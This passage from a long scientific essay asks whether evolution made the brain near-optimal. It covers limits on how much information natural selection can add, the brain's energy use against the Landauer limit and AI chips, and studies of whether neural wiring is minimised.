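Lynch's main example is how accurately cells copy their DNA. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so animals would generally be better off with more accurate copying. According to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, mutation rates are roughly inversely proportional to effective population size over a thousandfold range. The same article reports that enzymes for a cell's secondary chemistry are about 30 times less efficient on average than those for its central chemistry. This is consistent with selection improving a part less when it matters less to survival.

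There is good evidence that the drift-barrier hypothesis does not fully explain mutation rates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* compares observed mutation rates with the level at which drift should stop them from evolving any lower. Every species examined was well above that level. Baker's yeast had over 3,000 times as many mutations as the barrier allows for, and fruit flies had more than 100 times as many. Something other than drift must be keeping those rates up, and the article argues that it is selection. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* says the hypothesis may also not explain the differences among mammals, whose population sizes vary much less.

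Drift limits how finely selection can tune a gene, but a trait can fall short of that limit for other reasons. A trait that depends on many genes can also do better than the threshold suggests. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each of which had a good version that raised fitness by 1%. The threshold in a population that small is 2.5%, so drift should have outweighed selection on every gene. Yet the share of good gene copies settled at roughly two-thirds, compared with the half expected without selection. Selection had barely influenced any single gene, but the 1,000 small shifts together produced a population that would almost never have arisen by chance.

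### How much information selection can add

We can also measure the spread of genes in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all the eyes blue, the species has gained one bit. Counting bits gives a limit on how much design selection could have put into a brain, whatever the brain's details.

Worden derived such a limit in 1995. If couples have N offspring on average and the population stays the same size, two of the N survive to breed. Selecting two out of N supplies at most log2(N/2) bits of information per generation, which is one bit for four offspring. Those bits have to cover the design of the whole body, including the brain. For illustration, Worden allots a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain and multiplies by the 100 million generations since the first complex animals. This gives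 a limit of about 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte, on the design of any animal's brain.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999, as Worden recounts. In MacKay's model, a genome has G letters, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good letters. The population doubles every generation and the worse half dies. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation, because good mutations in different families compete and only one family wins. With sex, a child can inherit good letters from two families. The mixing also keeps the children varied, with a spread of about √G letters, so removing the worse half raises the average by about that much each generation. For the 10^8 bits that Worden uses for the human genome, the gain is about 10,000 bits per generation.

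Worden objects that the benefits of good letters don't simply add up. Cells make energy through a chain of chemical reactions, and if the enzyme for one reaction fails, improving the others achieves nothing. A neural circuit also needs many parts that fit together. In Worden's example, a new sense organ takes 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages that each raise fitness by 2%, every stage needs about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations and the species gains about 0.03 bits per generation.

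This is a fair criticism of MacKay's model, but the example also makes a weak assumption, that each stage must wait for the one before. Sex can't make a single gene spread faster, as Worden points out. It does allow many genes to spread at the same time, provided that each is useful without the others. The answer therefore depends on how many improvements to a brain are useful by themselves, which nobody has measured.

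Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit on how much information selection can add to the genome per generation. Their proof doesn't assume that the benefits of good DNA letters add up. The limit is proportional to the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally animals reproduce. If selection acts on both parents, the limit is twice that product. In their hypothetical human example, an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits give 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations.

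| Limit | Most bits gained per generation | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worden | 1, with four offspring per couple | Meant for all species, with or without sex |
| MacKay, without sex | About 1 | Good letters add up |
| MacKay, with sex | About 10,000, for a genome of 10^8 bits | Good letters add up |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600, in their human example | Approached only when selection on each gene is weak |

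According to Hledík and colleagues, earlier limits were much stricter because they didn't account for chance. Strong selection uses up a lot of reproductive inequality to spread a gene quickly, although the gene might have become just as common under weaker selection. Weak selection on many genes accumulates more information for the same amount of inequality. But they think human evolution probably didn't come close to 600 bits per generation, since some selection was strong and some of it later reversed.

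The disagreement matters most for what is distinctively human. Over 80,000 generations, a tenth of a bit per generation adds up to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, while 600 bits per generation adds up to 6 megabytes for the whole body. (Worden gives 10,000 generations for two million years, which would make a generation 200 years long.) Worden concludes that the human brain is mainly a larger version of other primates' brains, with at most a few percent of new design. That may well be true, but it follows from a mathematical speed limit only if the strict version of the limit is right. If it is true, evolution's search was shortest for the parts of the design that set humans apart.

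Whatever the limit was, only part of selection's power went toward improving brains. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of it went elsewhere, such as to the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Selection also had to remove the same lethal mutations many times, because eliminating a mutation doesn't prevent it from arising again.

### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

At two bits per letter, the human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so storing one bit about each would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. A full wiring diagram would need about 37 bits per synapse to identify the target neuron among 10^11. For 10^14 synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

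The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). Animals are born able to do a great deal, so the genome must strongly influence their wiring, but it can't list the connections one by one. Zador concluded that the genome specifies rules for wiring a growing brain, for example that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another type. A short rule can produce billions of connections if they follow a regular pattern, and learning then adjusts them.

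In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether so little information could be enough. They compressed the weights of artificial neural networks into a much smaller set of numbers, which served as the genome and generated the full set of weights. Several standard kinds of network could be compressed by several orders of magnitude and still come close to the performance of fully trained networks before any further training. On the more complex problems, the compressed networks were also better at learning new tasks, perhaps because compression had removed details that suited only the original task.

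This shows that a small genome could in principle encode a lot of skill, but not how much skill the human genome encodes, because the researchers chose the networks and the tasks, and real development works through proteins and cell growth.

In an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette rejects the common claim that evolution programmed the brain, for two reasons. Programming means writing instructions for a purpose, and natural selection has no purpose, so Brette calls the idea "intelligent design, not Darwinism". A programmer can also change any part of a program at will, while mutations can't set the strength of a chosen synapse. They alter proteins and growth, which typically leads to something like a bigger brain or a different pattern of folds.

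The complaint about purpose is right if people mean the word literally, but it doesn't affect the numbers in this section, because a search without a purpose still has a size. Brette's other point matters more, because it means that evolution's changes were less precise than those engineers can make. Someone training an artificial network can strengthen one connection and leave the rest alone. But a mutation that changes a growth rule changes every circuit the rule helps to build, so an improvement to one circuit can fail because it damages another.

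Over half a billion years, selection acted on the rules by which brains grow and learn, according to how whole animals fared. This long search provides only limited evidence about whether an adult brain's detailed wiring is near-optimal, because that wiring develops within a single lifetime and is lost at death.

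## How close the brain's energy use is to physical limits

If the brain is near-optimal in anything, it may be energy use. Physicists can check this because they know the least energy that some operations can take, but the answer depends on which minimum they use. A spike in the human cortex probably uses only about a quarter more energy than the minimum needed to change the voltage across the neuron's membrane, but billions of times the minimum needed to erase a single bit.

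### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a machine stores a bit as a particle in one of two hollows, the left one for 0 and the right one for 1. To erase the bit, the machine has to bring the particle to the left hollow wherever it started, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the machine and its surroundings lose possible states overall. The surroundings must therefore gain some, which they do by taking up heat. The least heat per bit is

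E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. Bérut and colleagues confirmed the principle in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), using a microscopic bead in a laser trap as the bit. The heat approached the limit as they erased the bit more slowly.

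The limit applies only to erasing information, and some computing erases nothing. A circuit that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0 loses no information, because a second flip restores the original. A circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 does lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In principle, a reversible computer could avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and later running the steps backwards to clear them. Brains and present chips compute irreversibly, discarding the information and the energy that carried it.

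### Twenty watts shared among the synapses

The simplest comparison divides the brain's power by the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. At 20 watts, this gives 2 × 10^-13 joules per arrival if there are 10^14 arrivals a second, and 2 × 10^-14 joules if there are 10^15. These energies are between 7 million and 70 million times the Landauer limit.

Counting molecules gives a similar answer. Cells power most of their work by splitting a small molecule called ATP. Each ATP releases about 20 kT, according to the article *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, enough to erase 29 bits at the Landauer limit. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates that one synaptic transmission uses about 100,000 ATP, or 2.9 million times the limit for erasing one bit. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) instead uses glucose consumption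 and synapse density to estimate that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP a second, enough to erase 5 to 8 million bits. If a spike arrives at the synapse once a second, the synapse uses 5 to 8 million times the one-bit limit per spike. If a spike arrives every ten seconds, it uses ten times as much per spike.

The size of the gap is fairly certain if one synaptic event counts as one operation and each operation erases one bit, but either assumption could be wrong. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle instead counted the jumps a spike makes between gaps in an axon's insulation. Each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules, which is 1.7 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. A synaptic event may also erase more than one bit, because the synapse combines the arriving signal with its own stored weight and may then change that weight. If that takes ten erasures, the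 gap is a tenth as large. For the brain to be at the limit, each event would have to erase millions of bits, but a whole synapse is estimated to store only around five.

The ratio compares the brain's energy use with a physical limit that applies to every machine, whatever its materials. It doesn't show which machines can be built, so it also isn't evidence that anyone could build a brain that uses a millionth of the energy.

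The limit is more useful for ruling things out, as in Carlsmith's ceiling on the computing that 20 watts could power. *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells* (2021) applies the same reasoning to single cells and finds that they don't have enough energy to keep updating the state of all their proteins, as a computer updates its memory. They couldn't do it even once a second, and their energy falls short by factors of 10^10 to 10^15. If the brain computed with every molecule it has, it would need far more energy than it gets, at least if the computing is irreversible.

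### Where the 79% comes from

Ma and Guo's figure of 79% seems incompatible with a ratio in the millions. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the calculation behind it. The calculation starts from 6.24 × 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and assumes that each erases 128 bits, the length of two double-precision numbers. That makes 8 × 10^20 erasures a second, which require 2.37 watts at the Landauer limit.

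The efficiency estimate depends almost entirely on the first number. Ma and Guo got it by simulating small networks and scaling the results up to a whole brain, and they describe it as a maximum. If it were spread over 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events, each event would erase 800,000 to 8 million bits. Their second method gives 1.72 × 10^18 operations a second, which lowers the efficiency from 79% to 22%. With Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, and everything else unchanged, the efficiency is about 0.01%.

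They also take the high efficiency as support for their estimates of storage and computing power, because they expect evolution to have brought the brain close to its limit. This reasoning assumes that evolution did so, so it can't also be evidence for it. The 79% figure is a property of their model, and the direct counts of energy per synaptic event are much better evidence.

### What the brain spends its energy on

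An estimated 400 miles of capillaries carry glucose and oxygen through the brain, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Brain cells use these to make ATP, and most of the ATP used for signalling goes on pumping sodium out of cells. A resting neuron keeps its sodium low. Signals let sodium in, and a pump then uses one ATP molecule to remove every three sodium ions. The energy needed to pump out the sodium after a signal can therefore be calculated from the number of ions the signal let in.

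In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) combined measurements of cell shape, membrane and ion currents to estimate how a typical neuron in rodent grey matter uses energy. Spikes took 47% of the signalling energy, the receptors that respond to arriving chemicals took 34%, and keeping cells ready to fire took 13%.

Attwell and Laughlin took one of their inputs from the squid's giant axon, where a spike lets in four times the minimum sodium it needs, and assumed the same ratio for mammals. The minimum is the voltage change multiplied by the membrane's capacitance (the charge it takes to change the voltage by one volt). Real spikes let in more because sodium flowing in raises the voltage while potassium flowing out lowers it. When both kinds of channel are open at once, the two currents partly cancel, and the cell has to pump back ions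 that did not contribute to the voltage change.

Mammals turned out to waste much less. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) recalculated the budget with newer measurements of the overlap.

| Cell | Sodium entry, as a multiple of the minimum |
| --- | --- |
| Squid giant axon | 4 |
| Purkinje cell (cerebellum) | 2 |
| Mossy fibre (hippocampus) | 1.3 |
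| Pyramidal cell (cortex) | 1.24 |
| Granule cell (cerebellum, from a model) | 1.04 |

With these values, the share of cortical signalling energy that goes on spikes fell from 47% to 21%. Receptors now take half. The new budget predicts a total of 27 micromoles of ATP per gram a minute, including an allowance for housekeeping such as replacing worn-out proteins, while measurements in rats give 33 to 50. So the method accounts for between half and four-fifths of what the tissue really uses. Howarth and colleagues think that the housekeeping is the likeliest source of the difference, since estimates of its share run from 25% to 50%. (That leaves 10 to 15 of the human brain's 20 watts for signalling, several times the 3 watts that Ma and Guo allow.)

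The table is some of the best evidence for a near-optimal brain. The size of the voltage swing and the area and capacitance of the membrane set the minimum amount of sodium that must enter a cell during a spike. In rodents, a typical output cell of the cortex is within 24% of that minimum. Selection should be good at finding small, repeated savings like this. The squid uses its giant axon mainly for sudden escapes, so speed probably matters more there than avoiding waste.

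The same spike, however, uses far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for the information it carries. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that a spike uses 23 picojoules (2.3 × 10^-11 joules), enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the limit. *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* argues that pumping the ions back is the neuron's version of erasing, because it returns the cell to its starting state. That may well be the right place to apply the limit, but a spike doesn't carry anything like 7.8 billion bits. The cell needs so many ions because it has to change the voltage of a long, thin tube of fatty membrane by about a tenth of a volt. A signal that didn't have to charge a membrane could avoid using this energy, but no neuron has one that works over long distances.

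### Computing is cheap and communicating is expensive

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the energy budget differently. They counted only the work of combining a neuron's inputs until it fires as computation, and counted spikes and the release of chemicals as communication. They estimated that computation in the human cortex uses less than 0.2 watts and long-distance communication over 20 times as much. Their 2021 version revised the estimates to 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35. Such a large change within a year shows how uncertain the split is, though communication uses most of the energy in both versions.

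Levy and Calvert believe that the cortex is optimal in computation per joule, once the energy used for communication is included. They also report that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the physical minimum energy. Both can be true because the optimum is for a system built from neurons and their wiring, whereas the physical minimum applies to any system.

Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson measured energy per bit much earlier, in the eyes of blowflies (*The metabolic cost of neural information*, 1998). They recorded how photoreceptors and the cells they connect to respond to varying light. They compared the signal with the noise to find how many bits a second each cell carried, and estimated ATP use from the ion currents. Carrying one bit took about 10,000 ATP molecules at a single synapse and 1 million to 10 million in a whole cell, whether the cell used spikes or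 smoothly varying voltages. That is 290,000 times the Landauer limit for the synapse and 29 million to 290 million times the limit for the cell.

The cell uses more energy per bit because it has to be precise. It averages the signals from many noisy synapses, and this has diminishing returns because quadrupling the number of synapses only halves the noise, which adds at most one bit. Laughlin and colleagues concluded that weak, noisy pathways use less energy per bit than strong ones. A brain can therefore save energy by spreading information over many noisy channels, as long as no single channel has to be precise.

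### Half a million times less efficient?

Yudkowsky (2021) made the best-known claim that the brain wastes energy, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He called the brain's computation "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit" because sending a signal along a neuron's fibres means moving ions across the membrane, thousands at a time, at every point on the way. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient. ATP synthase is more than 1.5 billion years old, and all of metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger, and whatever makes human intelligence general is much younger still, so Yudkowsky expected it to be even less efficient than neurons.

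The essay doesn't derive its figure of half a million times the Landauer limit. The figure is close to the 290,000 for a bit at a fly's synapse, and smaller than the 7 to 70 million for a synaptic event in the human brain. It is therefore reasonable as a comparison with the bare Landauer limit, and may even understate how far the brain is from that limit.

Cannell thinks the Landauer limit alone, which is 0.0185 electronvolts at body temperature, is the wrong comparison. *Brain Efficiency* builds up a higher minimum in three steps.

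The first step accounts for errors caused by heat, which constantly jostles any small device. A bit that holds only the minimum energy is about as likely to be wrong as right, but the risk of error falls exponentially as the energy rises. Cannell gives an error rate of 49% at 0.02 electronvolts and 1% at 0.1, and by 1 electronvolt errors are extremely rare. A usable bit therefore needs 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, or 5 to 50 times the Landauer limit.

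Sending bits along wires also takes energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of devices, each about a nanometre long, and each device uses the full energy of one bit to pass the bit along. At 1 electronvolt per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre takes roughly 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules), or about 10 femtojoules at the lower reliability. Real chips use about this much. For the brain, Cannell assumes around a million kilometres of axons and dendrites carrying 10 bits a second, and estimates that this takes 0.1 to 1 watt.

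The last step is arithmetic at the synapse, which Cannell compares to multiplying an incoming signal by a stored weight. The synapse does this in analog form, representing a number by how many ions flow. If N ions flow on average, chance makes the number vary by about √N. To tell apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number, the gap between levels, N/256, must be at least √N, so N must be at least 256², or about 65,000. Cannell's more careful estimate is about 100,000. Each ion takes roughly 0.1 electronvolts of energy, and the brain's synapses do 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, so they need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

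The minimum power for the brain's wires and synapses together is between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum, and concludes that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit "given its size". A smaller brain would have shorter wires, so Cannell allows a gap of a few orders of magnitude if size can vary. If the brain uses 20 watts instead of 10, the ratio is 10 to 100.

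Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree less than they seem to. DaemonicSigil, a LessWrong writer who criticised Cannell's argument, puts Cannell's minimum energy for one multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts. That is about 320,000 times the Landauer limit, not far from Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. Cannell thinks much of the energy Yudkowsky calls waste is needed to do an 8-bit multiplication in analog form. They disagree mainly about whether a synapse needs to do such a demanding operation.

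Yudkowsky and Cannell argued about how close the brain is to the physical limit on energy efficiency in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a contest that a reader of Cannell's work set up in 2023. Yudkowsky asked how a system that releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike, and then pumps them all back, could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell replied that the synapse reads a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that precision requires many molecules. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't explain why the 10,000-fold redundancy was necessary.

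The weak point in Cannell's case is the choice of 8 bits. Each additional bit of precision multiplies the number of ions by four, so a 5-bit synapse needs only about 1,000, 64 times fewer than an 8-bit one. Cannell reports that researchers have measured roughly 5 bits in synapses of the hippocampus, but chooses a higher figure because artificial networks need around 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn and because the most precise synapses dominate the total. Both reasons are sound enough to consider, but a 64-fold uncertainty makes it hard to settle the answer within a factor of ten, as Cannell aims to do.

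### Which limit counts?

Cannell disputed Yudkowsky's figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). DaemonicSigil replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), which objects to each of the three steps.

- **Reliable bits.** A reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold it in place, but a machine doesn't have to throw that energy away afterwards. It can recover most of it when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat.
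- **Wires.** Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive full of data can drift through space for any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.
- **Multiplication.** Nothing in physics requires analog arithmetic. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases at most 16 bits. At 0.02 electronvolts each, that is 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's 6,000.

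Cannell answered that the claim had always been about conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain and are the only kind people know how to build. These computers do turn the energy in a bit into heat. The figure of 0.32 electronvolts also leaves out the many intermediate results that a conventional multiplier produces and erases. A reversible machine would have to keep all of them until it could undo them, and small errors from heat would build up in the meantime. Cannell did agree to write "limits for conventional computation" in future.

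I would put the result this way if the matter were settled by physics alone: DaemonicSigil wins.

No law of thermodynamics puts the brain close to a limit, so none rules out a far more efficient machine. But the objections don't show how to build one. DaemonicSigil points to superconductors, which carry current without loss and can already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell thinks they will be impractical for a long time, but that is an engineering forecast and deserves much less confidence than a law of physics.

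The step about wires also fails for conventional wires, which is a more serious problem. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports a counterexample from a contestant called spxtr, who looked up an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. When one watt of signal enters the cable, about 0.9 watts turns into heat, and the remaining signal can still carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10. The cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, but a true physical minimum would apply to it as well. According to spxtr, chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of many engineering constraints, so Cannell's match with real chips isn't evidence for the theory.

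Steven Byrnes, another of the winners, explained why a wire should not be modelled as a row of devices. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. The wire holds one bit, and no part of it has to copy that bit from its neighbour and erase the previous one. The contest's organiser, who had earlier given a talk supporting Cannell's view, now considers the model "likely invalid".

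Unlike metal wires, axons have to renew the signal as it travels. Their energy use rises with length, at a rate that depends on membrane and voltage, as in the energy budget by Howarth and colleagues. That budget is a sounder basis for judging the brain's wiring than Cannell's figure in nanometres, and it supports the narrower conclusion that spikes use little energy for signals that have to charge a membrane. How well the brain's layout keeps its axons short is a separate question.

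### Brains and AI chips

Comparisons between brains and computers often make the brain look millions of times more energy-efficient. The review *Information Thermodynamics* compares the brain's 10 to 20 watts with the roughly 400,000 watts used by the supercomputer that the Blue Brain Project ran to simulate neurons realistically. That measures the power a computer needs to imitate neurons, and it may need much less to do the same job in its own way. Ma and Guo estimate that the brain is eight orders of magnitude more efficient than the latest chips, but this relies on their very high estimate of the brain's computing rate. They also count double-precision arithmetic, while AI mostly uses shorter numbers that take much less energy to process.

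A fairer comparison uses a chip made for AI. By Nvidia's specifications, its B200 processor draws up to 1,000 watts and can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 0.44 picojoules per operation. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it uses 0.02 picojoules for each, 22 times less than the chip. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, the chip could be anywhere from more than four times as efficient as the brain to 2,200 times less efficient. With 4-bit numbers, which many AI systems now use to produce answers, the B200 is about four times as efficient as it is with 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips rarely reach their rated speed, and data centres also use energy for cooling and networking.

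| Event | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| One bit across a fly's synapse | 9 × 10^-16 | 290,000 |
| Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analog multiplication | 1 × 10^-15 | 320,000 |
| Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million |
| One synaptic event in the human brain | 2 × 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-13 | 7 to 70 million |
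| One 16-bit operation on a B200 | 4 × 10^-13 | 150 million |
| One spike in a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^-11 | 8 billion |
| Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory | 1 × 10^-9 | 440 billion |

Chips lose most of their energy fetching numbers. Fetching them takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to figures from a review by Dally and colleagues that *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites. The addition itself takes no more energy than a synaptic event. A synapse doesn't need to fetch its weight, because it stores the weight where it uses it.

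Cannell estimated that an artificial network with as many weights as the brain has synapses would use about 3,000 joules to read every weight once from memory three centimetres away. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain moves only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than the weights.

Chips can use less energy per task by fetching a weight once and using it for many tasks. Cannell estimated in 2022 that holding a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics processors, which could then run around 1,000 copies of it at once. Much of the brain's energy advantage therefore disappears when a machine serves many users at once. The advantage is greatest over a battery-powered robot that runs a single copy.

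Engineers are also building analog chips that, like synapses, multiply numbers where they store them. The best designs in Cannell's survey come close to the energy that *Brain Efficiency* estimates for a synapse, but only below 4 bits of precision.

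## Wiring, size and neural codes compared with calculated optima

Axons use energy and take up space, so selection should favour brains that keep them short. Neuroscientists test this by choosing a quantity to minimise, such as the total length of wiring, calculating the arrangement that minimises it, and comparing that arrangement with the one in the real animal.

Suppose three clusters of neurons, A, B and C, sit in a row, one millimetre apart. Five wires join A to B, three join A to C, and one joins B to C. In the order A, B, C, the wires total 5 + 1 + (3 × 2) = 12 millimetres. The order A, C, B needs 14 millimetres and B, A, C needs 10, so putting A in the middle uses the least wire.

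The method is open to Gould and Lewontin's complaint, because researchers who have already seen the animal can keep changing the quantity they minimize until the calculated optimum matches what they saw. A match is most convincing when they chose that quantity in advance and many other layouts could have been optimal.

Christopher Cherniak's test on the roundworm *C. elegans* comes close to that standard. The worm's neurons form 11 clusters, called ganglia, which can be ordered in about 40 million (11!) ways. Cherniak used a computer to check them all, and reported in *Network Optimization in the Brain* (1991) that the real order needs the least wire. If wire length had nothing to do with the layout, the chance of the real order being the best would be one in 40 million.

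The cortex has too many areas for an exhaustive search of possible layouts, so Cherniak tested a simpler rule, that connected areas should touch. The visual areas of cats and macaques followed it well. But among the possible worm layouts, Cherniak (2002) found that the rule accounts for only 5% of the variation in wire length, although the layouts that follow it best are also among those with the shortest wiring. The cortex result is therefore much weaker evidence that wiring is minimized than the worm result.

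### Moving single neurons

Cherniak rearranged whole ganglia but not the neurons inside them. Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, calculated the best position for each of 279 neurons in the worm. Most neurons were close to their calculated positions, but some were far away. Chen and colleagues suggested that these exceptions help to guide growing axons or issue commands to other neurons, and they proposed changing the quantity being minimized to account for these roles. The explanation may well be right, but they designed the change around the exceptions, so the better fit is weak evidence for it.

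Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, reached a less favorable result. They kept every connection but rearranged the parts. Even 95 cortical areas can be arranged in 10^148 ways, so their program searched by repeatedly rotating three randomly chosen parts among their positions. Early on, it accepted some changes that lengthened the wiring, which helped it escape local optima. It found layouts with 48% less wire for 277 of the worm's neurons and 32% less for the macaque cortex.

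Some of this saving isn't realistic. The largest visual areas of the macaque cover about 1,200 square millimetres and some other areas about 50, so they can't simply swap places. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, the saving fell to 12.5%. For the worm, they measured straight lines between cell bodies, which can misstate the length of wires that run to muscles and sense organs. They doubted that this could explain a saving of almost half, since connections to muscles are under 6% of the total.

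The macaque cortex isn't even at a local optimum for wire length, because 29% of all possible swaps between two areas would shorten the wiring. Its layout is still much better than chance, since every fully random arrangement that Kaiser and Hilgetag sampled needed at least 14% more wire.

Kaiser and Hilgetag argued that the extra wire keeps signal paths short. More than a tenth of the macaque's connections span over 40 millimetres, and these let a signal cross the cortex in a few steps. When they replaced the real connections with the same number of links between near neighbours, they saved up to 90% of the wire, but signals had to pass through more neurons or areas. Each extra step adds delay and noise, and a single synapse can fail to pass on a spike 50% to 90% of the time.

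The real networks have nearly the fewest steps possible, but so do networks with random connections, which come within about 2% of the minimum on a scale from the fewest steps to the most. Because short paths are this easy to get, they aren't strong support for this explanation on their own, and only their combination with fairly little wire needs explaining. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (2010) likewise found that wire length alone can't account for the worm's connections, and looked for a compromise between wire and steps.

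### When changing the cost is fair

Researchers can also revise a theory after a failed prediction in a way that adds evidence. If a branching network minimises its total length, each junction should join exactly three branches, lying in one plane at 120 degrees to each other. *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2025) tested this in human and fly neurons, blood vessels, trees, corals and a small flowering plant. Only 79% of the junctions in human neurons joined three branches. In all six kinds of network, the junctions were usually not flat and the angles did not cluster around 120 degrees.

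Meng and colleagues then minimized surface area instead of length. This allows four thick branches to meet at a junction, and it also predicts that a thin branch should leave a thick one at a right angle over a wide range of thicknesses. They found such side branches in every network. In the human sample, 98% of the 4,003 side branches they identified ended in a synapse.

The second measure is more believable than length because it predicted details that length couldn't. It also fits corals and trees, which don't think, so the match is evidence that neurons are built economically but only weak evidence of how well they compute.

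### Tests on whole wiring maps

Researchers can now run these tests on far larger maps. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) covers a whole fly brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure of neural connectomes* (2024) compares maps from fly, mouse and human tissue with random networks that share some of their properties. Limiting the total length of wire helps these networks reproduce all three maps, but they also need to match the pattern of which neurons connect to which. In each map, connections become sparser over a similar distance, about 9 or 10 times the width of a cell body.

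Brain wiring may also be optimised for the variety of information each neuron receives. A neuron gets more diverse information if some of its connections come from far away, but long connections use more wire. Physics Magazine describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who held the total length of wire fixed and varied the mix of long and short connections. Variety was greatest at the mix seen in real brains, though nobody knows whether selection favoured variety in this sense.

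None of these tests measures how well the wiring performs a task. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, turned the fly map into an artificial network that took its input from a model of the fly's eye. They trained it to tell colours apart, to distinguish circles from stars, and to judge which of two colours had more dots. Training could weaken a connection but never make it stronger than its number of synapses allowed. They then did the same with four kinds of scrambled map. Every network mastered telling colours apart, so only the other two tasks can show a difference between the real map and the scrambled ones.

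| Scrambled map | Total wire | Average connection | Accuracy against the real map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random partners | Much more | Much longer | Higher |
| Random partners, then connections removed at random | Same | Longer | Higher |
| Synapses shuffled among pairs a similar distance apart | Same | Same | Slightly lower |
| Same partners, with connection strengths shuffled | Same | Same | Slightly lower |

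The real map was more accurate than shuffles that kept both its total wiring length and its mix of long and short connections. Random wiring with the same total length was more accurate than the real map and used fewer connections. The abstract's claim that the real map is more accurate "at matched wiring cost" is therefore true only of the first comparison. On the shapes, the real map scored 64%, and random wiring without a wire limit scored 70%.

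This doesn't mean a fly would see better with random wiring, because the test favoured long wires. Signals had only three steps to get from the eye to the cells that gave the answer, and each step took the same time however long the connection was. In a real fly, long wires would be slower and harder for the embryo to grow. The test also covered only two demanding tasks, while a fly has to do many others with the same brain. The experiment shows that the fly's wiring is good among close alternatives, and that this conclusion depends on which alternatives the researchers call realistic.

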